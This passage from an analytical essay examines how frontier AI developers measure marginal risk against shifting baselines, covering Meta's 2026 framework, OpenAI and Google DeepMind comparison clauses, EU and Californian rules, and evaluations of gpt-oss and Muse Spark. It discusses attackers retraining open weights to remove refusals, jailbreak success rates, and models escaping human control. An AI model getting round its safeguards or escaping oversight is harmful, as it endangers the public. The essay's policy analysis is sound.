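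A developer could exploit the marginal rule by releasing a large advance in stages. A model that adds 12 points at once breaks the 5-point limit, but three versions that add 4 points each do not. A developer that releases models often may get the same result without intending to.

Risk grows faster still if the limit on each release's added risk is a percentage of the current risk instead of a fixed number of points. If each release may raise the risk by a tenth, eight releases can more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). This may be what Raman and colleagues had in mind when they warned that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth" in risk. They saw some value in comparing a new model with other models instead of the web, but they rejected approving each open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and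 bad risk management policy".

Small steps are also hard to measure, as with models A and B. An uplift study would again need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the 4 points added by the fifth release, but only about 40 in each group to detect the full rise from 3% to 23%.

### Increases that no test covers

In the table, the tests together cover all the added risk, but in practice some of that risk may appear after a release. Tse and colleagues point out that comparing a model with its predecessors on release day does not show how much harm it could cause later, partly because further fine-tuning can weaken its safety protections.

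Suppose an open-weight model adds 4 points on release day but 7 a year later, once people have fine-tuned it and built tools for it. The next developer compares its model with this improved version, so the extra 3 points become part of the baseline even though nobody tested them against the limit. Tse and colleagues propose explicit triggers for evaluating such changes. For open weights, such an evaluation can only inform defenders and other developers.

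A different gap opens when several companies develop models at the same time and each treats the others' models as given. In the discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter gives an example with three developers. Each has an independent 80% chance of building a dangerous system, and the figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe if at least one of them does. The total risk is

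0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

Without the third developer, it would be

0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%

The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 points, and so does each of the others if it regards itself as the third. All three would pass a 5-point marginal rule. Their separate contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, because for each developer, the other two would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. A company working on the system alone would add 72 points.

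This is the two-fires problem with probabilities. It also explains the concern in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* about companies that each point to the others' recklessness. Each company's figure can be accurate even though together the companies are responsible for a risk that none would accept alone. The post compares developers that reason this way to a badly run laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would let that laboratory carry on just because others may be equally careless.

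The comparison fits some dangers better than others. An attacker who can already use A may gain nothing from B, but a second careless laboratory adds another chance of an accident. GovAI makes the same distinction for AI. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding another like it could roughly double the risk. Harmful medical advice also increases with the number of people who use badly protected models. For these dangers, a new model adds nearly as much risk even if a similar one already exists.

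### Whether defences keep up

Defenders of a moving baseline can reply that society adapts. After a release that helps hackers, companies patch their software and improve their monitoring, so hackers using the next release face stronger defences. A fixed baseline of 2021 tools could make a model look dangerous because of attacks that no longer work.

In the five-release example, suppose that defenders remove 3 of the 4 added points before each new release. The risk after the fifth release is then

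5 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 8 points above *R*₀

instead of 20. If they removed all 4 points each time, the risk would never be more than 4 points above where it started. A marginal rule could then work indefinitely.

The reply therefore depends on how quickly defences improve compared with how often developers release models. If developers released twice as often and defenders worked at the same pace, defenders would remove only 1.5 points between releases, and the total after five releases would be 14.

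Adaptation is also easier against some threats than others. Google DeepMind's framework cites "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" as reasons not to demand the most expensive protection for the weights of a model that greatly helps hackers. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, it cites the difficulty of building defences against certain threats. A company can install a software patch overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer.

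A marginal test can't show whether adaptation is happening. It compares the world just before a release with the world just after, so it misses any changes between releases. Finding out whether defenders removed 3 points or none requires comparing today's risk with *R*₀. Anyone who relies on adaptation to justify small increases therefore has a reason to measure the total.

Rule-writers also have to decide whether to compare today's risk with the risk in the past or with what it would be today without AI. Suppose an attack succeeded 3% of the time in 2021. Today it would succeed 1% of the time without AI, because defences have improved, and 6% of the time with it. The risk has risen by 3 points since 2021, but AI adds 5 points to what it would otherwise be. The 3-point figure is better for deciding whether the world has become too dangerous, and the 5-point figure for deciding how much of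 the danger comes from AI. The 5-point figure is hard to estimate if the better defences also use AI.

### Comparison clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a fixed baseline to decide how dangerous a model is, but they let other companies' models influence how well they protect it. Suppose model A is already public with weak safeguards, and one of the two builds model B, which is equally capable. B still reaches that company's threshold, but the company may change the safeguards it requires.

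OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

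If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and the other developer's stop 20%, OpenAI could lower its own to 21% and still be more protective. Only the first condition, which requires a careful judgement about overall risk, would prevent that. Making this judgement requires knowing how capable the other model is, how well its safeguards work and whether attackers would switch to it. GovAI argues that each is hard to establish. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Attackers may also not know that a more dangerous model exists, in which case weakening the safeguards on a famous one could help them.

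An open-weight release is the most likely event to trigger the clause, because users can remove the developer's safeguards. It is also the easiest to confirm, since OpenAI can download the model and test it. One company's open-weight release could therefore weaken the safeguards on other companies' closed models.

Rival models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this judgement, so it could decide that moderate safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, without announcing an adjustment.

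The clause dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop the *Preparedness Framework* in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European rules. That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework when it placed its model Astra at the Critical level for hacking (*Path to Astra*).

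Google DeepMind's provision is broader and has fewer conditions. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind does not promise to announce that it has relied on this argument or to stay more protective than the other developer. The company also considers how well its own safeguards work, how widely it plans to deploy the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones.

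Google DeepMind's current text is version 3.1, from April 2026. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for a similar provision in version 3.0 because the provision weakened the company's definition of how much risk it would tolerate. All twelve companies they reviewed scored below 25% for defining that tolerance in a way outsiders could verify.

Google DeepMind does not list other companies' models among the factors it considers when judging safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. This difference makes sense if, as GovAI argues, such risks add up across models. But the list only gives examples, so Google DeepMind could still consider other companies' models.

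Google DeepMind also considers rivals when it decides how securely to store a model's weights. It may accept less than its recommended level of security if the model's protection matches that of similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The second exception allows open-weight releases above a threshold. But security can't protect weights once they are public, so the decision to release them depends entirely on how Google DeepMind judges those benefits and risks.

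### The European and Californian rules

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code can give a model a lighter assessment if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about it to make a meaningful comparison. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences.

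A developer therefore can't use this provision to excuse B by pointing to an equally dangerous A. The limit on added risk is close to zero, so successive releases can't each add 4 points. Tiny differences could still add up if each new model became the reference for the next, which is a reason to keep comparing new models with one that has been fully assessed.

European transport regulators use a similar principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB. GovAI explains that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those people have already downloaded. Two equally safe models can therefore pose more risk together than either does alone, particularly if the danger is an accident.

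The Code is more permissive about protecting models from theft. GovAI reads the Code's sixth commitment, on security, as allowing comparison with open-weight models. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anybody can download. GovAI found it less clear whether developers could use the same argument for safeguards against misuse.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

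Under this wording, a textbook or an ordinary website counts as an alternative, but a rival AI model does not. If models A and B give the same dangerous instructions and those instructions can't be found anywhere else, the exclusion doesn't apply to either model. The wording therefore prevents the baseline from rising each time a developer publishes a more capable model. On a plain reading, though, someone could get around it by posting A's answer on a website, because the information would then be available from a source other than a foundation model.

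The exclusion is also narrow because it covers only information a model provides, so it has little relevance to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. The law doesn't specify which models a company may release. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and a company can choose a different baseline in its framework. For example, its baseline for release decisions could include every rival model, even though the legal definition of catastrophic risk leaves those models out.

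### A fixed baseline and a cumulative cap

The simplest remedy is to measure every model against a world without AI. This prevents the rising-baseline problem because the baseline excludes other AI models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written such a baseline into their thresholds. It also allows smaller studies, like the earlier example with 40-person groups.

However, a realistic control group becomes harder to assemble each year. Search engines now include AI answers, and many participants have learned skills with AI's help. Researchers can block AI tools during a study, but they can't undo what participants have already learned from them. They may have to rely more on historical data and expert estimates, which are less reliable than a good experiment.

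A fixed baseline can also block a release for no benefit. Suppose A has already raised the risk by 20 points, and B is a substitute that adds no further risk. Under a 5-point fixed-baseline rule, B's developer would have to withhold it, even though this would prevent no attacks. The same would apply to every later model until defences brought the total below 5 points. Companies would face strong pressure to abandon the rule, or to add exceptions like those OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have.

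A cumulative cap is a fixed-baseline rule with a higher limit, used alongside a marginal rule. A regulator might allow each release to add up to 5 points but cap the total from all releases at 10. In the five-release example, the first two would go ahead and bring the total to 8. The third would bring it to 12, so its developer would have to reduce the risk or wait for better defences.

Such a cap has to apply to the whole industry. If five companies each set a 10-point cap on their own releases, the total could reach 50 points. No company can enforce a shared cap alone, and all of them would have a reason to hurry because the first to release would use up most of the allowance. Somebody would have to decide how to divide the allowance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. But it recommends that such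 limits inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

Other industries set limits on risk itself. British nuclear regulation treats a plant's risk as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. An operator can't justify exceeding the limit by pointing to a worse plant. But the limit applies to each plant separately, so the total risk can still rise as companies build more plants. A limit for each AI model would have the same weakness.

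Withdrawing a closed model frees its share of the cap at once, while an open-weight model keeps using its share until defences improve or the model becomes obsolete for attackers. A regulator would so have grounds to leave a larger safety margin before approving open weights, even if the model adds no more risk on release day than a closed one.

### Reporting both measures

A developer can also report both figures. For the fifth release in the example, it would report that the model adds 4 points to the current risk and that AI has added 20 points in all. The marginal figure helps the developer decide whether withholding this model would prevent harm, while the total helps everyone else judge whether small increases have added up to a large one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses the danger of a gradually rising baseline and notes that safety standards define risk by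 the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Of the two figures, only the total is a step towards measuring risk that way.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors that affect risk. They also recommend preparing to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Without that preparation, every company could report a small addition to a large total risk and release its model anyway, with the same result as under a marginal rule.

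Reporting would do more if a high total risk led to some action even when the marginal risk was low. Anthropic's May 2025 policy included a version of this. The company said that if it lowered its safeguards because a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to reduce it. A developer could also pay for defences, delay the release until they were ready, or agree with competitors to hold back together.

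These measures have to start earlier for open weights. Companies that offer closed models can respond to a dangerous total by tightening their safeguards together, if they can agree to. If models at the same level are already public, tightening safeguards on the closed ones achieves much less, because attackers can switch to the public ones. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to know the total, and how close it is to the most that anyone would accept, before its release becomes part of everyone else's baseline.

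## Whether "substantially contribute" removes the problem

Meta changed its baseline in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026. Parts of the new framework compare a model with a world that has no advanced AI. Both upper tiers now depend mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines substantially contributing as being "a material factor in a given outcome". The critical tier also no longer requires Meta to stop development. A model can now reach that tier more easily, but the consequence is milder, at least on paper.

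### What Meta changed

| Provision | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tier: test | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Critical tier: consequence | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
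| Critical tier: access | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| High tier: test | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling one | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High tier: consequence | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| "Uniquely enabling" | An essential controlling factor, without which the scenario would not occur | An essential controlling factor |
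| "Net new" outcome | Nobody can achieve it with existing tools | Nobody can achieve it with existing tools but without general-purpose AI |
| Cost of a cyberattack | Compared with black-market prices | Compared with a world without frontier AI |
| Control group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |

In a change log at the end of the new framework, Meta describes "substantially contribute" as the replacement for "uniquely enable" in both upper tiers. That is accurate only for the critical tier. In 2025, the high tier, which governed release, depended on "significant uplift", so Meta never had to show that a model met the "uniquely enable" test before withholding it. "Substantially contribute" is not clearly easier to meet than "significant uplift".

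In 2025, a large improvement on one key task was enough for the high tier. Now the model has to be a material factor in the outcome. Take the earlier four-step plan, but suppose that attackers who reach the last step get through it only 1 time in 1,000. A model that raises the chance at the first step from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the overall chance from

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000075

to

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000225

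The 60-point gain on a key task would have put this model in the high tier in 2025. Under the new wording, Meta could call it moderate because almost every attempt still fails at the last step. In other ways the new wording is broader, since it requires only that a model "could" contribute to any scenario in a plausible deployment.

One of the two reasons a model can now be critical is that continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). For chemical and biological risks, Meta also mentions theft of the weights, use inside the company and autonomous action by the model. This is an improvement, because the 2025 rule barely covered harm that a model could do before its release.

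Read literally, though, this reason could apply to nearly every high-tier model, because Meta assigns tiers before it considers safeguards, and a thief with the weights would get as much help as someone who had downloaded them. Meta can't have meant that, since the high tier would then be almost empty, but it gave no general test for telling the two tiers apart.

The other reason is the old uniqueness test, which a model still does not meet if an equally dangerous one is already public. As in 2025, the test affects only whether Meta may keep developing the model, because reaching the high tier is enough to block a release without mitigations.

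Meta dropped the sentence about a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model" and kept the phrase "an essential controlling factor". This makes the definition vaguer but not obviously broader, because a model is hardly essential if another one would do just as well.

### Comparing a model with a world without AI

Under the 2026 definition of "net new", an outcome stays on Meta's list as long as nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI, no matter how many AI models make it possible. A competitor's model can therefore no longer take an outcome off the list.

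The cyber scenarios changed in a similar way. Suppose an intrusion costs $1 million without AI, $100,000 with a competitor's model and $95,000 with Meta's. Meta's model saves $905,000 compared with having no AI, but only $5,000 compared with using the competitor's model. The black-market price that Meta used as its benchmark in 2025 would probably have fallen as criminals adopted the competitor's model.

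The definition of frontier AI creates another drafting problem. The scenarios refer to what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", but the appendix defines frontier AI as a model "that we are developing for deployment". Together, these passages describe a world without Meta's frontier models but with everyone else's. That reading would defeat the purpose of the change, so Meta presumably meant all frontier models. Even then, the baseline could include older AI models that no longer count as frontier, and it would rise as more models lost that status. The "net new" criterion avoids this because it excludes general-purpose AI altogether.

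A larger problem is that Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has "existing AI models". In the earlier example of two equal models, an uplift study of model B would show no effect once model A was public, while a comparison with a world without AI would show an effect of 6 points.

Both comparisons can affect the same decision. Meta starts with quick tests and may then run an uplift study on a model that does well on them. If its managers rely on the study, B looks moderate and they can publish the weights. If they rely on the baseline in the cyber scenarios, B may be high. A third group with no AI would provide both figures, but Meta would still have to decide which one determines the tier.

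Existing models could also affect the result because Meta's tests depend on what counts as a bottleneck. Meta tests whether a model can automate a step that is "a current bottleneck" for attackers, and in biology it looks for performance good enough to remove "existing bottlenecks". A step that a competitor's public model already performs well might no longer count as a bottleneck.

Apart from these gaps, "material factor" deals with rival models much better than the uniqueness test did. It resembles the courts' substantial-factor test and is vague in the same way. Meta did not define "material", so its managers still decide how much help is enough.

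### Partial help and the new scenarios

In 2025, a model had to show every enabling capability before Meta tested whether it could enable a scenario. The 2026 framework requires less before further testing. In cybersecurity, a strong score in one category of simple challenges is enough to trigger harder tests, which include automating a single bottleneck step. Meta also wrote that it may explore how a model works "in combination with other models". Such tests could reveal whether an attacker can make up for one model's gaps with another, though Meta did not promise to run them.

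Meta also rewrote several scenarios. The 2025 network intrusion scenario required complete automation of an attack on a fully patched, well-defended company. The new version requires only a substantial contribution to an attack on a network whose security is typical of its kind. But the attack must now cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta did not specify how large a loss counts as significant. A model that helped criminals rob hundreds of small firms might therefore meet the test only if Meta adds the losses together.

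In biology, Meta removed the scenario in which small cells of people with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. In the scenario that replaced it, such cells learn to increase the impact of an otherwise minor attack. In the other small-cell scenario, the cells must now acquire "scientific capabilities", whereas the 2025 version also required operational ones. These changes could give more weight to tests of knowledge, and AI has helped novices far more on those tests than in the laboratory.

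### The cybersecurity tests

The 2025 framework had no numerical thresholds. The new one has several, and the first applies to simple hacking challenges, in which a model must break into a single, lightly defended target to find a hidden piece of text. Meta measures the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts, known as pass@10. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower, and Meta does not test it further for this purpose.

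This threshold is easier to reach than it may sound. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each challenge on a single attempt, it reaches the threshold when

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75

which gives *p* ≈ 0.13. A model can therefore fail 87% of its attempts and still go on to the next round. That is sensible for a screening test, since an attacker can usually try again and a missed danger costs more than an unnecessary test.

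A model that reaches the threshold is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it in the proposed way until the realistic tests are complete. These tests include attacking a network of several machines with standard defences, automating a bottleneck step, and finding and exploiting serious flaws in a large, real codebase.

Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm the high rating. In the first, a model completes at least one difficult attack on a corporate-scale network from start to finish, within ten attempts and without setting off any alerts. In the second, a model produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, where an attack would plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

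The examples don't entirely match the rest of the section. Meta says the high rating depends on "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is neither reliable nor consistent. Automating a single bottleneck step is among the tests but not among the examples of a high result, so it is unclear whether partial help is enough. An intrusion that sets off an alert would not meet the first example, even though some victims have nobody watching for alerts.

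Still, neither example involves a comparison with other models. If ten public models can already break into the test network, an eleventh that can do so also meets the threshold. This is probably the most important change in the framework for a developer of open-weight models, because an absolute threshold does not become easier to stay under as competitors publish more capable models.

Meta returns to comparisons after a model reaches the threshold. It promises to study how much the capability helps defenders as well as attackers, and to consider giving defenders earlier or wider access. It does not say that a benefit to defenders can cancel a high rating.

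### The biological refusal scores

For biology, the most specific numbers concern safeguards. A model above the moderate tier must reliably refuse dangerous requests before Meta deploys it outside the company. Meta's example is BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under each of the usual attacks on its safeguards. Meta may set higher requirements for a more dangerous model or a riskier deployment.

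These are low figures for a safeguard that is supposed to reduce a high risk to a moderate one. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who asked five times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If an attack leaves only 40% of responses safe, three independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. Repetition then helps less, but anyone could still get harmful answers to a fifth of the test. A single harmful answer is also far from enough to build a weapon, but a model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time under attack does not fit Meta's own description of "reliable refusal".

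Meta can do much better than its minimum. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark, a closed model Meta launched the day after the date on the framework, refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. The same refusal rate would provide much less protection in an open-weight model.

### Users who can retrain the model

Even a score of 98% is no guide to how an open-weight model will respond once a user has trained its refusals away. It still helps predict what happens when ordinary users ask a dangerous question or a hosting company runs the model unchanged.

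The 2026 framework takes this into account. For open-weight releases, Meta said it would consider adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". It also promised to train the model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model. Its cybersecurity tests of a planned open-weight release include fine-tuned versions.

Meta did not set a pass mark for the retrained model. It set no minimum for the computing power, data or skill an attacker should need to undo a safeguard, and it did not say whether the BioTIER figures apply before or after retraining. A model could pass before retraining even if an attacker could remove its refusals in an afternoon, but if the figures apply after retraining, refusal training alone will rarely be enough to pass.

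The second reading fits the framework better. Meta wrote that mitigations must withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy", and retraining is a realistic attack on public weights. On that reading, Meta can release the weights of a high-tier model only if it reduces the model's ability to cause harm, rather than just training it to refuse harmful requests.

One way to do this is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among the company's protections. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes another open-weight developer's research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. These methods need a different test from refusals, in which Meta would have to try to teach the model the missing knowledge and measure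 the resources required.

### An easier trigger and a weaker consequence

The new consequences are weaker than the old ones, but by less than the headings in Meta's table of tiers suggest. In 2025, Meta already allowed mitigation down to moderate risk in both upper tiers, so "do not release" meant "do not release until the risk is moderate", which is close to what "deploy with mitigations" means now.

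The new framework is also more specific about proof. Meta must define, implement and validate the mitigations before deployment, and for a model that is high-risk in biology, it requires "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations withstand attack. Meta promises to publish a report on each frontier release with the tier, the test results and the reasons for its decision, and to update that report if it later publishes the weights of a closed model. Outsiders still can't overrule Meta, but they will have more information to check.

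The bigger loss is the freeze on development that Meta promised in 2025. Under the 2026 table, development can proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not define "acceptable". Elsewhere, the framework sets a stricter condition, that safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate or lower before development continues.

Meta wrote that the security needed for a critical model is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need wider access to the weights than such security allows. This suggests that work would still stop for a time if a model were rated critical. Meta also removed the procedure that let it find another barrier, add a scenario and move the model down to the high tier. It can still consider barriers such as restricted materials, but only as part of the general assessment.

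The two frameworks give different results for different models:

| Model that Meta wants to publish | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| First to enable a scenario, with no lasting mitigation | Critical: stop development | Critical: do not publish; develop only if the risk is acceptable |
| Equal to a dangerous model that is already public | Moderate if an uplift study finds no effect: publish | High if Meta compares it with a world without AI: do not publish without a lasting mitigation |
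| Greatly improves one key step, while a later step stops almost everyone | High: do not publish | Possibly moderate: publish |

The rule arguably constrains Meta more now. Few models could meet the uniqueness test, so the order to stop would seldom have applied. A milder rule can prevent more harm if it covers many more models. Within months, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 high before mitigation, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). It released the model in July after judging that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

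On the opposite reading, Meta gave up its only clear promise to stop and replaced it with permission to continue whenever its own managers are satisfied. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the tier, and either may decide on deployment, though the framework elsewhere requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Both work for the company that wants to release the model. If they set a low standard for mitigations, an easier trigger only sends more models through the same permissive process.

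For open weights, the first reading is more convincing, provided that Meta uses the baseline without AI and tests safeguards on retrained copies. Few mitigations still work after the weights are published, so "deploy with mitigations" then comes close to a ban on publishing a high-tier model. If Meta instead relies on uplift studies with existing AI models, or counts removable refusals as mitigations, the new framework could permit nearly everything the old one did. For development, the second reading is more convincing, because "acceptable" is weaker than "stop" and the wider trigger only partly offsets that weakness.

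### Meta's explanation and a third framework

Meta did not explain why it changed the wording. It promised in the new framework that the change log would include "a justification for the modification" for each update, but the log lists the changes without reasons. In its announcement the next day, Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and said that it covered more kinds of risk and strengthened deployment decisions. Meta also said that the same standards apply to open and closed models. Without a reason for the change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations", outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta was correcting a badly designed rule or relaxing an inconvenient one.

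One possible explanation is California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster. Meta's "material factor" is close to that wording. A company that has to report its risks under one standard has good reason to use the same standard in its own tests. But neither the change log nor the announcement mentions this.

Meta was still applying the April framework on 9 July, when it published its report on Muse Spark 1.1. By October, it was referring to another, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta evaluated the model under this framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement includes neither the thresholds nor the model's tier, so it does not establish whether "substantially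 contribute" is still the standard.

Meta also said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone would be able to download the weights. Meta reported "strong safeguards" in the announcement but did not specify whether it measured them on the original model or on retrained copies.

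## What happened when open-weight models were judged this way

Meta's "uniquely enable" rule was in force for 14 months, from February 2025 to April 2026. Meta's main open-weight release in that time was Llama 4, in April 2025.

### Llama 4

The 2025 framework allowed Meta to release Llama 4 only if the model gave no significant uplift towards any threat scenario. Publishing the weights therefore implied a moderate rating, but Meta disclosed little about how it reached that rating. The model card published with the weights mentions expert-designed tests of whether the models could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. It also describes hacking challenges that Meta set for Llama 4 and comparable models, and concludes that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The card gives no scores for these tests and names no tier, so outsiders can't tell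 how close the model came to significant uplift.

Meta published some scores a year later, when it compared a new model with Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two published Llama 4 models. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives these scores on biology tests, in percent. Kimi K2.5 is an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 | Muse Spark |
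|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.2 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 26.1 | 41.6 | 49.7 |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 44.9 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7 | 79.5 | 87.3 |
| Analysing DNA sequences with software | 75.5 | 94.2 | 97.3 |

Maverick was the weakest of the three on every test, and on virology it scored about half as high as Muse Spark. These tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting rather than uplift, and Meta reported the scores long after it had released the weights. Still, they suggest that Llama 4 was probably too weak to give significant uplift. That would explain the release, and the word "uniquely" would have made no difference.

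### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, under its *Preparedness Framework*. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's indicative "High" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement.

That result applied to the model as OpenAI released it. Since anyone with the weights can change the model, the company also estimated how dangerous someone could make it. It trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High in both areas. The paper also reports that, compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might "marginally increase" biological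 capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 indirectly applies a fixed threshold. If o3 was below the threshold and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, then the retrained gpt-oss was below it too. This argument depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the threshold.

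The comparison with open-weight models measures marginal risk. OpenAI hoped other developers would find its approach useful, but if they adopt only the comparison and not the fixed threshold, the baseline can rise with each release.

OpenAI's estimate also reflects what its own engineers could achieve in August 2025. Few attackers have their skill or computing power, so the estimate may well have been too high for most attackers at the time. But it could become too low as training methods and tools improve.

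Meta's 2025 framework would probably have allowed gpt-oss as well, because a marginal increase over existing AI models is hard to call significant uplift. So although the case is a good example of how to test an open-weight model, it doesn't show much about which company's rule was stricter.

### Muse Spark reaches the high tier

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model inside its own products. It was the first model Meta assessed publicly under the 2026 framework. Meta rated it high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate for cybersecurity and for loss of control, the danger that people could no longer supervise or stop a model.

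The most important evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta and its consultants chose because these tasks would normally hold an attacker back. They covered chemical threats, biological threats and the practical side of carrying out an attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an average score of at least 50% "possibly enabling" and at least 70% "likely enabling".

Meta ran the same tasks on three unnamed open-weight models. It described Model A as close to the best open-weight model then available. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at the "possibly enabling" level or better. It leaves out some tasks that Model C refused.

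| Tasks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 of the 44 tasks. Model A, whose weights were already public, reached it on 29, which is a tie for most purposes.

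This is the closest we have to a real example of the two equal models discussed earlier. Under the 2025 wording, Muse Spark would almost certainly not have been rated critical, since an attacker without it could have used Model A. It might not even have been rated high, because if Meta had run an uplift study and given the control group Model A, as its definition allowed, it would probably have found no significant difference. Meta instead wrote that it focused "most on the absolute performance" of its own model, and the existence of an equal model did not lower the rating.

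If these scores were enough to put Muse Spark in the high-risk tier before safeguards, they should have been enough to put Model A there too. Meta did not rate Model A, but Meta's standard implies that anyone could already download a high-risk model.

Meta used Model A to mark every model's answers, including its own. AI models sometimes favour their own work, so Muse Spark's real lead could have been larger. The experts had also listed mistakes that would ruin a plan, but Meta left these out of the results because the experts disagreed about how to define them, so a plan with a fatal flaw could still have counted as possibly enabling. On the other hand, Meta gave the models no tools or internet access and described the results as a lower bound.

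The standard of proof was low, which is appropriate for a warning. In its summary of the evidence, Meta concluded only that it could not rule out Muse Spark contributing to a catastrophe. A second group of security specialists reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could lower barriers for attackers.

### Safeguards for a closed model

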